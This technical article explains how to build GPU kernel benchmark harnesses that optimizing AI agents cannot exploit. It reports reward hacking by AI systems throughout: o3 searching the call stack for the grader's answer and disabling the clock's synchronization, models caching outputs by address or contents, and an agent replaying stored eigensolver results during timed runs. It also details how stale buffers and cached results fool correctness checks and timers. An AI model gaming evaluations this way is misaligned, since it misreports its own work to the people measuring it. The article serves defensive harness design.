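# How to build evaluation harnesses that optimizing agents cannot exploit through leftover state

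## What a harness measures and what it takes for granted

An evaluation harness is a program that tests other programs. It supplies inputs to a piece of submitted code (the candidate), compares the outputs with those of a trusted and usually slow implementation (the reference), and measures how long the candidate takes. Programming contests and computing benchmarks have used harnesses for decades. In the last two years, AI systems have begun to write many of the candidates, often by rewriting the same code hundreds of times and submitting each version for a score. These systems, called optimizing agents, sometimes produce code that passes the correctness check and records an excellent time without doing the computation.

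Much of the evidence comes from GPU kernels. A GPU is a processor that does many simple calculations in parallel, and a kernel is a function that runs on it, such as one that multiplies two matrices. AI models spend most of their running time inside kernels, so a faster kernel saves money and electricity. Kernels also suit automated search, because a program can check a kernel's output against a reference and measure its speed as a single number.

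### A harness in ten lines

```
 1  x = make_inputs(shape, seed)
 2  expected = reference(x)
 3  output = candidate(x)              # warm-up call
 4  require max_difference(output, expected) <= tolerance
 5  start.record()
 6  repeat 100 times:
 7      candidate(x)
 8  stop.record()
 9  synchronize()
10  report elapsed_time(start, stop) / 100
```

This sketch condenses the procedure for testing AI-written kernels in *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025). The procedure checks a kernel on five random inputs, makes three warm-up calls, then times 100 calls and reports their mean.

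Line 1 fills arrays with random numbers, using a seed to make the sequence repeatable. In KernelBench the values vary but each task's input shapes stay fixed. For example, one task always multiplies a 256-by-131,072 matrix by a 131,072-by-256 one. Line 2 gets the right answer from the reference, which in KernelBench is ordinary code for PyTorch, a widely used neural network library.

Line 3 is the warm-up call. The first call to a kernel often does one-time work, such as compiling code or reserving memory, that hardly matters to someone who will call the kernel a million times, so the harness makes that call before it starts timing. In this sketch, line 4 checks only the output of the warm-up call, so the harness never checks what the hundred timed calls return.

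Line 4 checks for closeness rather than equality because computers round fractional numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different sum, so two correct kernels seldom agree to the last digit. The tolerance is the largest difference that still counts as correct. Proof would be better than testing, but as Ouyang and colleagues point out, no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. They chose to test each kernel on five random inputs after an experiment with 100 generated kernels. The 50 that passed all five tests also passed 100 out of 100 tests, and the 19 that returned wrong values failed every test. This is decent evidence that five tests catch ordinary mistakes, but much weaker evidence that they catch mistakes in code that a search has selected for passing.

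Lines 5 to 8 enclose the timed region. Repetition averages out noise, which was small in KernelBench, where the standard deviation stayed below 3% of the mean. The speedup is the reference's time divided by the candidate's, so if the reference takes 2 milliseconds and the candidate takes 1, the speedup is two.

### Queues, clocks and memory on a GPU

In line 7, the CPU, which runs the harness, does little more than put a request in a queue and move on. According to *Asynchronous Execution*, a chapter of NVIDIA's guide to its CUDA programming system, a kernel launch returns immediately, perhaps before the GPU has started on it. A timer on the CPU could therefore measure how long it takes to submit a hundred requests. Line 9 makes the CPU wait until the GPU has finished. PyTorch's *CUDA semantics* warns that timings without this step are inaccurate.

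The queue is a stream. Work within one stream runs in order, and work on different streams can run at the same time. The `start` and `stop` objects in the sketch are events, markers that record the time when they reach the front of their stream. Two events around a kernel time it accurately, but they mark positions in one stream only. If a candidate puts its work on a second stream, the `stop` event can reach the front of the first while the second is still busy.

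The L2 cache is a small, fast store for recently used data that sits between the GPU's main memory and its arithmetic units. After the first pass through line 7, some of `x` may already be in the cache, and later calls then run faster than they would on new data. The timing function in TileLang, a language for writing kernels, flushes the cache between runs. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) does so by writing zeros over a 256-megabyte block before every timed call. Flushing is harder when the harness also wants new inputs for each call, because copying them into place pulls them into the cache. PyGPUBench, a timing library for adversarial settings, therefore clears the cache between the copy and the launch, which opens a short gap that a candidate could exploit.

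NVIDIA's *Stream-Ordered Memory Allocator* explains that the company's basic calls for reserving and releasing GPU memory are slow because they force all streams to synchronize. PyTorch avoids this delay with a caching allocator, which keeps freed blocks and reuses them without erasing them. A new array can therefore start out containing an earlier result. A block with such leftover data is called a stale buffer, and one caused some of the false speedups that the company Sakana AI announced in February 2025.

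GPUs store numbers in floating-point formats. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a mantissa that holds its digits. *Taxonomy of Small Floating-Point Formats* (2025), an explainer from the University of Washington's PLSE group, gives a five-bit example in which 01000 encodes 2. The first bit is the sign (plus), the next two are the exponent (2 to the power 1) and the last two are the mantissa (1.00). Using fewer bits reduces the data to move and speeds up arithmetic, but it also reduces range and accuracy. The ranges below, mostly from the cloud company Verda, are given as the number of times the smallest value can double before it reaches the largest.

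| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Range in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 277 |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | close to FP32 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 261 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | about 40 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | about 32 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | about 18 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | about 3.6 |

FP4 has only 15 distinct values, from −6 to 6, so NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, adds a shared scale factor for each block of 16 numbers. Lower precision can be much faster even near the top of the table. In an example from PyTorch, multiplying two 10,240-by-10,240 matrices on an A100 GPU takes 0.11 seconds in FP32 and 0.016 seconds in TF32, but the largest error, relative to the average size of an entry, rises from 0.000039 to 0.0022. Whether that error is acceptable depends on the use, and in the sketch only the tolerance in line 4 determines it.

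### Five premises

The harness prints a time t, and people conclude from it that the code computes the function correctly in time t. That conclusion requires five premises.

1. This call produced the output. The array that line 4 examines must hold what the candidate wrote, and not something that already lay in memory.
2. The call worked from this input and not from a remembered answer. Line 7 passes the same `x` a hundred times, after line 3 has already shown it to the candidate once.
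3. The clock covered all the work. Nothing may run on another stream, before the start marker or after the stop marker, and the clock must still be the one that the harness's author installed.
4. The output is accurate enough for the purpose, which a loose tolerance does not establish.
5. The tested inputs represent the real uses. The sketch tries one shape and one kind of random number.

Of the five, only the fourth has a line of its own in the sketch. The sections that follow take these premises in turn.

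Other benchmark designers have arrived at similar conditions. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels on Ascend AI processors, awards credit only when the evaluator can validate the output and attribute the measured runtime to the candidate's own kernel. These requirements cover the first four premises fairly well but do not address the fifth. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) does address it, arguing that testing a kernel by itself cannot fully capture how it behaves inside a complete AI framework. It therefore runs each kernel inside such a framework and measures the whole model's accuracy and response time.

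A harness also depends on its own code and data staying as their author left them. This is hard to ensure on a GPU. PyGPUBench notes that CUDA events have to be in the same process as the kernel they time, so the candidate and the clock share an address space. The trust boundary separates what a candidate can read or change from what it cannot. In the ten-line sketch, the expected answer, the tolerance and the clock are all on the candidate's side.

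### KernelBench, SOL-ExecBench and KernelBot

Three systems supply most of the cases.

KernelBench, released by Stanford and Princeton in February 2025, has 250 tasks, of which 100 are single operations, 100 are short sequences of operations and 50 are complete model architectures. Its metric, fast_p, is the fraction of tasks on which a candidate is both correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch, so fast_1 counts every correct kernel that is faster than PyTorch. The team later found that dozens of tasks finished in microseconds, so launching a kernel took far longer than running it. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* enlarged the inputs, which raised the runtime of one simple operation from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The UK AI Security Institute maintains its own implementation, Inspect Evals' *KernelBench*, which keeps the five correctness trials and 100 timed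 trials. Since March 2026 it has run candidates in a sandbox, a container isolated from the host machine.

SOL-ExecBench is NVIDIA's benchmark of 235 problems, which Lin and colleagues drew from 124 AI models. SOL stands for "speed of light", here the shortest running time that the hardware's peak arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth allow. With that bound written as $T_{SOL}$, the time of an already optimized baseline as $T_b$ and the candidate's time as $T_k$, the score is

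$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{SOL}}{(T_k - T_{SOL}) + (T_b - T_{SOL})}$$

A candidate that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. If the bound is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a candidate that takes 75 scores about 0.67. The harness is much more careful than the sketch. It makes ten warm-up calls and 50 timed calls in each of three trials, copies the inputs to new addresses for every run, locks the GPU's clock speed and runs each candidate in a separate process.

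KernelBot is a competition platform run by GPU MODE, an online community of GPU programmers. Participants send code to a bot on the chat service Discord, which runs it on hosted hardware and, as GPU MODE's *Getting Started* explains, ranks results separately for each type of GPU. Whoever sets a task supplies an input generator that takes a size and a seed, a reference kernel and a comparison function; GPU MODE's *Creating a Python Leaderboard* has templates for all three. The platform opened in March 2025 and received more than 25,000 submissions over its first two competitions, according to its founders' paper, *KernelBot*. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues later counted 182,798 submissions in 32 days across three competitions. The evaluation code is public, so entrants can read exactly how they will be scored. AMD's *New GPU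 MODE Virtual Hackathon* lists a first prize of $650,000 in one track.

### Cooperative candidates and searched ones

Ordinary benchmarking tools serve programmers who are timing their own code. The `do_bench` function in Triton, another language for kernels, warms up any given function for 25 milliseconds by default, times it for another 100 and returns the mean. It needs no protection against that function, since a programmer who fooled it would only mislead herself. PyGPUBench's developers describe such tools as assuming "a cooperative kernel".

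Automated search can break that assumption even if no one intends it to. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 versions of a kernel, and the best working one is twice as fast as the reference. Another version has a bug that makes it return immediately, but its output array happens to contain the right answer from an earlier step, so it appears to run 50 times as fast as the reference. A loop that keeps the top-scoring version will select the buggy one and start the next 1,000 versions from it.

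The feedback that helps such loops find faster kernels also leads them to flaws in the harness. When Ouyang and colleagues showed a model the execution and profiling results for its kernels and let it revise them, the share of single-operation tasks on which it beat PyTorch rose from 12% to 43%. KernelBench's *Evaluation* warns that exploits appear especially during reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own scores, and during evolutionary search.

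Such loops are now routine. A University of Washington team won a kernel contest at the MLSys conference with code written entirely by AI agents (SyFI, 2026). In another GPU MODE contest, described in *Auto-research with codex*, the programmer sankalp used an agent that could submit almost without limit and reached a 232-fold speedup over the baseline.

Some exploits are deliberate. *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, an account of a 2026 GPU MODE contest by an AI agent called Twinkle, describes how the agent spent days on numerical work, then read the evaluator closely and found a much quicker way to improve its score by exploiting the timer's boundary. Twinkle wrote that both approaches improved the score, but only the numerical work improved the requested solver.

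Reward hacking is the general name for raising the measured score without doing the task the score was designed to measure. Lin and colleagues, who flagged 14.5% of their own agents' submissions for it, describe "attempts to game the evaluator", which suggests a motive. The definition here doesn't require one, because the accidental bug among the 1,000 versions corrupts a ranking as much as a planned exploit does. Motive does affect how strong a defence has to be. A capable agent that has read the harness might search memory for the expected answer and then replace the clock, while an accidental bug is unlikely to do both.

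## Answers left behind in memory

The first premise, that the array being checked holds what the candidate wrote, can fail without any trickery if the buffer still holds old data.

### How an empty kernel passes

Take a task whose answer is a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix in FP32, about 67 megabytes, and a harness that runs the reference before the candidate.

1. The reference reserves a 67-megabyte block and writes the right answer into it.
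2. When no variable refers to that array any more, PyTorch's caching allocator takes the block back and adds it to its list of free memory, contents intact.
3. The candidate reserves its own output with `torch.empty`, which returns memory without clearing it. The allocator looks for a free block of the right size and finds the one from step 1.
4. The candidate writes nothing, through a bug or on purpose, and returns the array.
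5. The harness compares the array with the expected answer, finds no difference and records a pass, with a running time close to zero.

The ten-line sketch stores the answer in `expected`, and PyTorch never frees a block that a variable still refers to. Step 2 can still happen because there is often a second copy of the answer. A harness may convert the answer to another number format and drop the original. The reference may also leave a copy. For example, one KernelBench task multiplies two lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal. Its reference then sets everything above the diagonal of the product to zero. The product is already lower triangular, so the intermediate array and the final one are identical. PyTorch keeps the final array and frees the intermediate one just before the candidate runs.

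Banning `torch.empty` would unfairly slow down honest candidates. A kernel that writes every element doesn't need the memory cleared first, and clearing 67 megabytes takes an H100 GPU about 20 microseconds.

An implausibly high speedup can expose a kernel that does nothing, but a kernel that correctly computes only the top half of the matrix may show a speedup of about two, which would not look suspicious.

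### The AI CUDA Engineer

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (14 February 2025) describes an early case. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was using a modified KernelBench to test how well models write kernels. It threw out one result that was far too fast, and believed that `torch.empty` had given the candidate the reference's old memory with the answer still in it.

Six days later the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system with much larger reported speedups. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, described an evolutionary search over kernels. In each round the system showed language models up to five earlier kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, asked for better ones and tested four of them on a GPU. The median speedup over PyTorch across KernelBench's 250 tasks was 1.34-fold, but on the project page Sakana also advertised speedups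 of 381-fold for instance normalization (an operation that rescales data) and 147-fold for lower triangular matrix multiplication.

Sakana also published about 30,000 of the kernels, and a Twitter user called main_horse ran one of them and the PyTorch reference in both orders. The kernel passed when it ran second and failed when it ran first. A correct kernel gives the same output in either order, so this one had to be getting its answer from the PyTorch run.

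Sakana conceded the point within days. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) quotes a statement in which the company apologized and described a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that had let the system avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases". The amended paper, which credits main_horse, puts it at "a small percentage of cases". The archive has 17,481 kernels that the harness marked correct. If 1% of them were wrongly marked, there would be about 175 false results, most of them near the top of any ranking by speed, though the median would hardly change.

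Halfacree's article, published before the correction, reports that Sakana had discarded some early results before the announcement because the system was reusing output from an earlier PyTorch run. Sakana seems to have removed the instances it found without preventing further reuse. Its chief executive, David Ha, later told Nikkei Asia that the real gains looked closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

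Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revised work, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in September 2025. They ran a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13x, which fell to 1.49x once they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. The drop mostly reflects badly designed tasks rather than the memory bug. In one such task, PyTorch's own code did so much needless work that a kernel could beat it 51-fold without touching stale memory. They also built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench.

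The archive is still in use, and its users have to screen it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) uses Sakana's best kernels on 59 problems as a point of comparison. The researchers did not run the kernels to screen them. They had a language model read the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each problem, and moved on to the next fastest whenever the model flagged gaming. Reading should expose a kernel that does nothing, but a kernel that skips its last few rows because of an indexing error looks legitimate.

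### Running the candidate first

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) found the same flaw in KernelBench's own harness while using reinforcement learning to train a model to write kernels on 180 KernelBench tasks. The harness ran the reference immediately before the candidate, and the candidate's output could be placed in the memory block that had held the reference's output, so a kernel that computed only part of the answer still passed.

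In training, such a flaw does more than corrupt a table of results. Kevin's reward for a kernel that passed was

$$S = 0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{baseline}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}$$

and a kernel that failed got zero. An honest kernel that matches PyTorch's speed earns 1.3. One that does half the work in half the time earns 2.3 if the leftovers cover for it. The training method then scores each attempt against the others at the same task, by subtracting their mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If one attempt in 16 passes, it ends up nearly four standard deviations above the mean, whatever its speed. A false pass therefore does the most damage on tasks that are too hard for the model, where it may be the only pass. Baronio and colleagues make a similar observation about reward hacking in general.

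Their fix was to run the candidate before the reference. This takes little effort, and it works on the first trial with a new input because the right answer does not yet exist anywhere when the candidate runs.

It stops working when an input repeats, because the reference's answer from trial one is still in free memory during trial two. A harness that scores a thousand versions of a kernel in one long-running process, with the same seed each time, has this problem even if each version gets only one trial, because version 2 can read what the evaluation of version 1 left behind. The timed calls are also exposed, since they usually repeat an input that the correctness check has already used.

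Changing the input between trials stops a leftover answer from passing only if the correct answer changes by more than the tolerance. In some of the original KernelBench tasks, it hardly changed. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab cites the mean of a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive ones that sum to 1. The mean of n such numbers is always 1/n, so an answer left over from an earlier trial is still correct. The lab has since patched or replaced tasks whose outputs were uninformative.

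Running the candidate first also creates two smaller loopholes. The candidate can change the input before the reference uses it. If it overwrites `x` with zeros and the right answer for zeros is zero, it can return zeros and pass, so the harness should give it a copy of `x`. The candidate could also return an array whose memory it has already released, and the reference might then write the right answer into that memory. The harness can prevent this by copying the output somewhere safe before the reference starts.

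### Searching the process for the answer

All of this assumes that the candidate gets the answer by accident, when the allocator gives it memory that still contains it. A capable agent can also write code that searches memory for the answer.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast Triton kernel for prefix sums (running totals of a list). When one Python function calls another, the caller's variables stay in memory until the call returns, and the called function can inspect them. The code o3 wrote searched up the call stack, the chain of functions waiting for a call to return, until it found the array with the grader's precomputed answer, and returned that. It also disabled the step that makes the clock wait for the GPU to finish.

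If the code found no such array, it ran a real kernel, so anyone who tested it outside the grader would have seen an ordinary prefix sum.

Keeping the reference's output in a live variable, the obvious fix for stale buffers, stops the allocator from reusing that memory but also leaves the output where o3's code searched for it. In the ten-line sketch, `expected` is one frame up the call stack when line 3 runs.

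Answers can also be left outside memory. Another METR task gave the agent a script that fine-tunes a language model, which means training it further on new data. The agent had to make the script run faster while still producing nearly the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The baseline weights were available for comparison, so a script could copy them and skip the training. METR tested o3 with four different instructions added to the prompt, running each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and most runs still began with a plan to hack the score. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, 14 of 20 runs still began with such a plan.

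When METR tested an early version of o3, it found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, its broad set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high, or around 30%, on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, the agent eventually reward hacked in every run. Newer models have long since overtaken this one, and METR thought it had probably missed some cases. The gap between the two sets may be the more useful finding. METR suggests that it arose partly because agents on RE-Bench could read the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder.

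For the fine-tuning task, hiding the weights would leave the agent with nothing to check its work against. A better design would let the agent keep the weights, then grade its finished script on different training data against a reference run made after the script is finished. This would require an extra training run per dataset, but copying the weights file would no longer improve the agent's score.

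### A kernel that read garbage

In January 2026, the company Wafer reported a false pass in which the values left in memory were not the right answer. According to Wafer's *Case Study* (2026), an agent combined three KernelBench operations (a matrix multiplication, dropout and a softmax) into one kernel for AMD's MI300X chip, and the harness reported a 104.89x speedup.

The kernel used shared memory, a small, fast store that a group of threads has in common. The chip allows each group 65,536 bytes. The agent's main array took up all of that, and two more arrays of 128 bytes each, for intermediate results, put the kernel over the limit. The version of AMD's software on the test machine let it launch anyway, and the kernel returned garbage after 0.020 milliseconds.

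The garbage passed because the harness accepted any difference up to 0.001, which is much larger than a typical entry in the correct output. Each row of the softmax has 16,384 positive numbers that sum to 1, so a typical entry is about 0.00006. An array of zeros would probably have passed as well.

Wafer noticed because the reported time of 0.020 milliseconds looked wrong. The multiplication alone takes about 34 billion multiply-and-add steps, so finishing in that time would require 1.7 quadrillion steps a second. Wafer calls this roughly 1,000 times the chip's FP32 peak. That estimate looks too high, since AMD rates the chip at about 163 trillion operations a second. Counting each step as two operations gives about 20 times the peak, which is still impossible. Even so, the kernel passed again when the team re-tested it by hand with its existing defences. It would not run at all on a newer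 version of AMD's software.

Nothing here suggests intent. An agent that wanted to steal an answer would be unlikely to go 256 bytes over a limit to get random numbers. o3's code does suggest intent, because it had a function for finding the reference and a comment explaining the shortcut. It is harder to tell whether the Sakana kernels show intent, since an evolutionary search produced them.

The distinction matters for the choice of defence because accidental garbage, unlike a stolen answer, tends to change from run to run. Wafer's fix uses this variation to detect garbage. Its harness already ran each kernel several times to compare timings, and it now also keeps the outputs and requires them to match bit for bit when the input and random seed are the same. It also empties PyTorch's memory cache between runs, so that the same leftovers are less likely to turn up in the same place and hide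 the problem.

A determinism check misses any wrong answer that is the same on every run. A kernel passes if it always returns zeros, gets the same stale block of memory each time, or copies the grader's array. The check can also reject legitimate kernels. Some fast kernels let thousands of threads add to one total in whatever order they finish, and rounding then makes the last digits vary. To allow such kernels, a harness has to accept small differences between runs, which also lets some garbage output pass.

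### Closing the gaps

Several of these remedies fit together in a revised correctness check:

```
1  x = make_inputs(shape, new_seed)
2  fill_free_memory(NaN)
3  output = candidate(copy(x))
4  synchronize()
5  saved = copy_to_cpu(output)
6  expected = reference(x)
7  require max_difference(saved, expected) <= tolerance
```

Line 2 poisons the output by filling it with NaN ("not a number"), the floating-point value that results from operations like zero divided by zero. Any element that the candidate fails to write stays NaN, and the check on line 7 then fails because NaN is not less than or equal to anything. A harness that instead rejects a candidate when the difference is greater than the tolerance will accept NaN, because NaN is not greater than anything either.

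Poisoning is most reliable when the harness creates the output array itself, fills it with NaN and passes it to the candidate to write into. If candidates create their own outputs, the harness has to fill free blocks of the right size with NaN, which works only if the allocator then returns one of those blocks. A candidate can evade this by requesting a larger block or by calling the GPU driver directly. Integers have no NaN, so integer outputs need a fill value that the correct answer could never contain. The fill reaches only the GPU's main memory, whereas Wafer's overflow was in shared memory.

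Because NaN usually spreads through arithmetic, poisoning also exposes many kernels that use stale memory in their calculations. It misses some because the standard GPU max function ignores a NaN if the other number is valid. A stronger test would run the candidate twice on the same input, with different junk in free memory each time. A correct output depends only on the input, so if the result changes by more than rounding would explain, the candidate is reading memory it should not.

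Line 6 comes last so that there is no answer for the candidate to find, and line 1 ensures that none survives from an earlier trial. Running the reference in a separate process has much the same effect. It keeps the answer out of the candidate's call stack and allocator free list, but not out of any files the two processes share.

| False pass | Does NaN filling stop it? | Does a later reference on new data? | Does a repeat-run check? |
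|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that leaves its output partly or wholly unwritten | Yes, if the fill reaches that block | Yes, if answers differ between inputs | Not if the same stale block returns |
| o3's search of the call stack | No | Yes | No |
| Copied model weights | No | Yes | No |
| Wafer's overflow | Only if the kernel wrote nothing | No | Yes |

Some leftover state belongs to the task itself. A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary of what it has read, its hidden state, from each step to the next. KernelBench's original versions of these tasks stored the hidden state inside the model, and METR's filters flagged tasks that carried it from one call to the next. In those tasks, the right answer to an input depends on how many calls came before it. A legitimate kernel can therefore fail a repeat-run check, and the harness cannot distinguish state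 the task needs from stale state. In version 0.1, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab made the hidden state an explicit input and output of every such task, so the answer depends only on what the harness passes in. The reference then keeps no hidden state between calls, but a candidate kernel can still privately store its own results.

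## Results the candidate remembers

A candidate can pass the revised correctness check and still record a false time by storing its own results. It computes the right answer during an untimed call, saves it, and returns it when a timed call uses the same input. The candidate did produce the answer itself, but the measured time covers only the lookup.

Such a store, or cache, pairs each answer with a key that the candidate derives from the input. Before computing anything, the candidate checks whether the new input's key is already in the cache.

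### Four ways to recognize an input

A harness can defeat each kind of key, but usually another kind still works.

| What the key records | Change that defeats it | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| The Python object | Pass a clone in each call | The memory address |
| The memory address | Move the data before each call | The shape |
| The shape | Use inputs with different contents and check every output | The contents |
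| The contents | Never show the same contents twice | Storing parts of the work that do not change |

Line 7 of the ten-line sketch passes the same Python object a hundred times, so the simplest key is the identity number Python assigns to every object. Cloning the object defends against this, since a clone holds the same values but is a different object. The defence is not quite complete, because Python can reuse a deleted object's number for a new one.

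A clone can also end up at an old address, since PyTorch's allocator reuses freed blocks. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write faster kernels, and the model learned to write kernels that cached outputs by the input's address. When a later input arrived at an address already in the cache, the kernel returned the earlier input's output. That output should have failed the correctness check, but in a few cases it fell within the tolerance. In a timing loop that passes one array repeatedly, caching by address gives the right output every time.

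Li and colleagues instructed the model in its training prompt not to cache or reuse previous results. But a prompt does not change what the harness rewards. They also had a second model inspect any kernel whose reward jumped.

Moving the data defeats an address key but leaves the shape unchanged. In February 2026 a GPU MODE contributor, nataliakokoromyti, in *Fix batch-and-skip benchmark exploit via per-call timing*, described a submission that first recognized its inputs by object identity. Another contributor had proposed cloning and shuffling them. That would not have been enough, because the submission had a fallback that matched each new object to an old one by shape and then updated its list of addresses. (It used these matches to combine 15 calls into one, a way of hiding work from the clock.)

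If the candidate looks up saved results by input shape, it returns wrong answers when two inputs have the same shape but different contents. Looking them up by contents avoids this error, because the candidate reads some or all of the numbers and can tell the two inputs apart.

### The eigensolver that ran before the clock started

Twinkle's July 2026 contest entry used a contents key. The task was to find the eigendecompositions of batches of symmetric matrices on an NVIDIA B200 GPU. For each matrix A, the entry had to return a matrix of eigenvectors Q and a sorted list of eigenvalues L such that

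$$AQ = Q\,\mathrm{diag}(L), \qquad A = Q\,\mathrm{diag}(L)\,Q^T, \qquad Q^TQ = I$$

The checker tested all three equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The ranking used the geometric mean of the times on 13 workloads, which ranged from twenty 32-by-32 matrices to eight 2,048-by-2,048 ones. As Twinkle describes it, the exploit went like this:

1. The harness generated a fixed list of inputs for each workload.
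2. Before starting the clock, it passed clones of these inputs to the entry and checked the answers.
3. For each input, the entry made a key from the shape and 256 evenly spaced values. It found no match, so it ran a real eigensolver and stored Q and L under that key.
4. The harness cleared the GPU's L2 cache, started the clock and passed the same matrices again.
5. The entry made the same key, found the match and returned the stored Q and L.
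6. The harness stopped the clock and checked the answers again.

The entry scored 1.203 milliseconds, compared with 7.100 for second place and 29.9 for Twinkle's best honest version. Most of the entry's time went to copying the 256 samples to the CPU and looking up the key. This was probably slower than solving the smallest workload, which took the honest version 0.103 milliseconds. The honest version took 107 milliseconds on a batch of 640 dense 512-by-512 matrices.

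Every check passed because Q and L were the eigendecomposition of that matrix. The equations relate an output to an input, so they hold no matter when the entry computed the output. Comparing the output with a reference would have made no difference. Filling free memory with NaN wouldn't have helped either, because the entry had written every element of its answer.

Clearing the L2 cache did not help because the entry kept its stored eigenvectors in the GPU's main memory and its table of keys in the CPU's memory. It had set aside about 900 MiB for stored answers, enough for the 640 MiB of eigenvectors from the 640-matrix batch.

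The entry's key used only one in every 655,360 of the batch's roughly 168 million numbers. If two batches agreed at those positions and differed elsewhere, the entry would return the wrong answer for one of them, though the contest never exposed this flaw. A harness could catch it by changing a few values between calls, but a more careful candidate could pass that test by reading the whole input. Reading all 640 MiB takes less than 0.1 milliseconds at the B200's memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second.

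Small changes to the input also leave room for shortcuts. If only one row of the first matrix in a multiplication changes, only that row of the product changes, so a candidate that detects this can recompute one row and reuse the rest. Replacing all the input values removes this shortcut.

By the time Twinkle's account appeared, the cached entry was no longer in the ranking, and the remaining entry ranked 27th at 39.976 milliseconds. Twinkle treated the faster score as an exploit because the contest was meant to compare solvers that start from scratch. However, a service that often receives the same matrix might reasonably store the answer.

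### What SOL-ExecBench's defences stop

Lin and colleagues caught 67 submissions, or 1.6% of the total, replaying cached outputs. Agents computed a result during the correctness check, stored it in a global dictionary and copied it out during the timed runs.

SOL-ExecBench clones the inputs before every timed run, which stops cache keys that use the Python object. To stop keys that use the memory address, the harness places the data 256 bytes further along a reserved block of memory each time. This adds almost no overhead, since 50 timed runs move the data by less than 13 kilobytes in total. But the clones all hold the same numbers, so a candidate that ignores the address and returns its last answer will be right every time.

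The correctness trials use randomized inputs, so the contents change from one trial to the next. A candidate that caches results by shape alone returns the first trial's answer in the second trial and fails. A candidate that caches by memory address fails the same way if two trials happen to use the same address. The trials also catch a kernel that stops computing after its first success, which Lin and colleagues list as a separate exploit.

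None of this stops a submission from caching outputs under a key computed from the input's contents. The key differs between correctness trials, and it still matches when the timing loop repeats an input. Even if the timed input were new at the start of the loop, the first call would fill the cache for the rest. Lin and colleagues leave "semantic caching", which presumably includes contents keys, to a language model that reads each submission before it runs.

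*CANN Bench* offers a more direct remedy: a control that refreshes the inputs. It also has hidden test cases and a control that varies the addresses. However, both controls are optional, and in any run that repeats its inputs, the candidate can still use their contents to look up a saved result.

### New to the candidate and used once

Making the candidate's stored answers useless is better than trying to delete them, because a harness is unlikely to find them all. Twinkle lists some of the places the harness would have to search: Python globals, compiled extensions, the allocator's memory pools, files, shared memory and GPU buffers.

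A stored answer helps the candidate only if a timed call repeats an input from an earlier call, either an untimed one, such as the warm-up, or a timed one. To rule out both, the harness must give each timed call an input that is new to the candidate and use that input only once, as Twinkle recommends.

Keeping the seed secret satisfies only half of this rule. Suppose the harness draws one input from a secret seed, never shows it during warm-up and then times 100 calls on it. The candidate has to compute the answer in the first call, but it can look it up in the other 99. More generally, if the harness makes N timed calls on K distinct inputs, and the candidate can store every answer, the mean time is

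$$\bar{t} = \frac{K\,T + (N-K)\,c}{N}$$

where T is the time to compute an answer and c is the time to look one up. With T at 30 milliseconds and c at 1.2, close to the contest figures, 100 calls on one secret input average about 1.5 milliseconds. Ten secret inputs raise the average to about 4.1. Only 100 inputs for 100 calls give the true 30. A harness that reports the median does even worse, because the median equals the lookup time whenever fewer than half the inputs are distinct.

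The following loop applies the rule. The warm-up call, which comes before it, uses a seed of its own.

```
1  for i in 1 to 100:
2      x = make_inputs(shape, secret_seeds[i])
3      saved_x = copy(x)
4      clear_L2_cache()
5      start.record()
6      output = candidate(x)
7      stop.record()
8      synchronize()
9      check(output, reference(saved_x))
```

The seeds must be unpredictable as well as different. If the harness is public and counts up from seed 1, a candidate can generate all the inputs itself during the warm-up call and store the answers before timing starts, even though the harness has never passed it those inputs.

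Line 2 has another weakness if the harness relies on PyTorch's shared random number generator and does not set a new seed each time. A candidate that resets the generator to the same seed in every call will make the harness keep producing the same "new" input. This could happen by accident, since some kernels use random numbers with a fixed seed to make results repeatable.

PyGPUBench avoids this by generating all the benchmark inputs before the candidate runs. Its developers distrust the whole Python environment once any of the candidate's code has run. But the candidate might find the inputs if they already exist while it is running, so PyGPUBench keeps them in GPU memory that PyTorch does not track and copies each one into place just before the launch.

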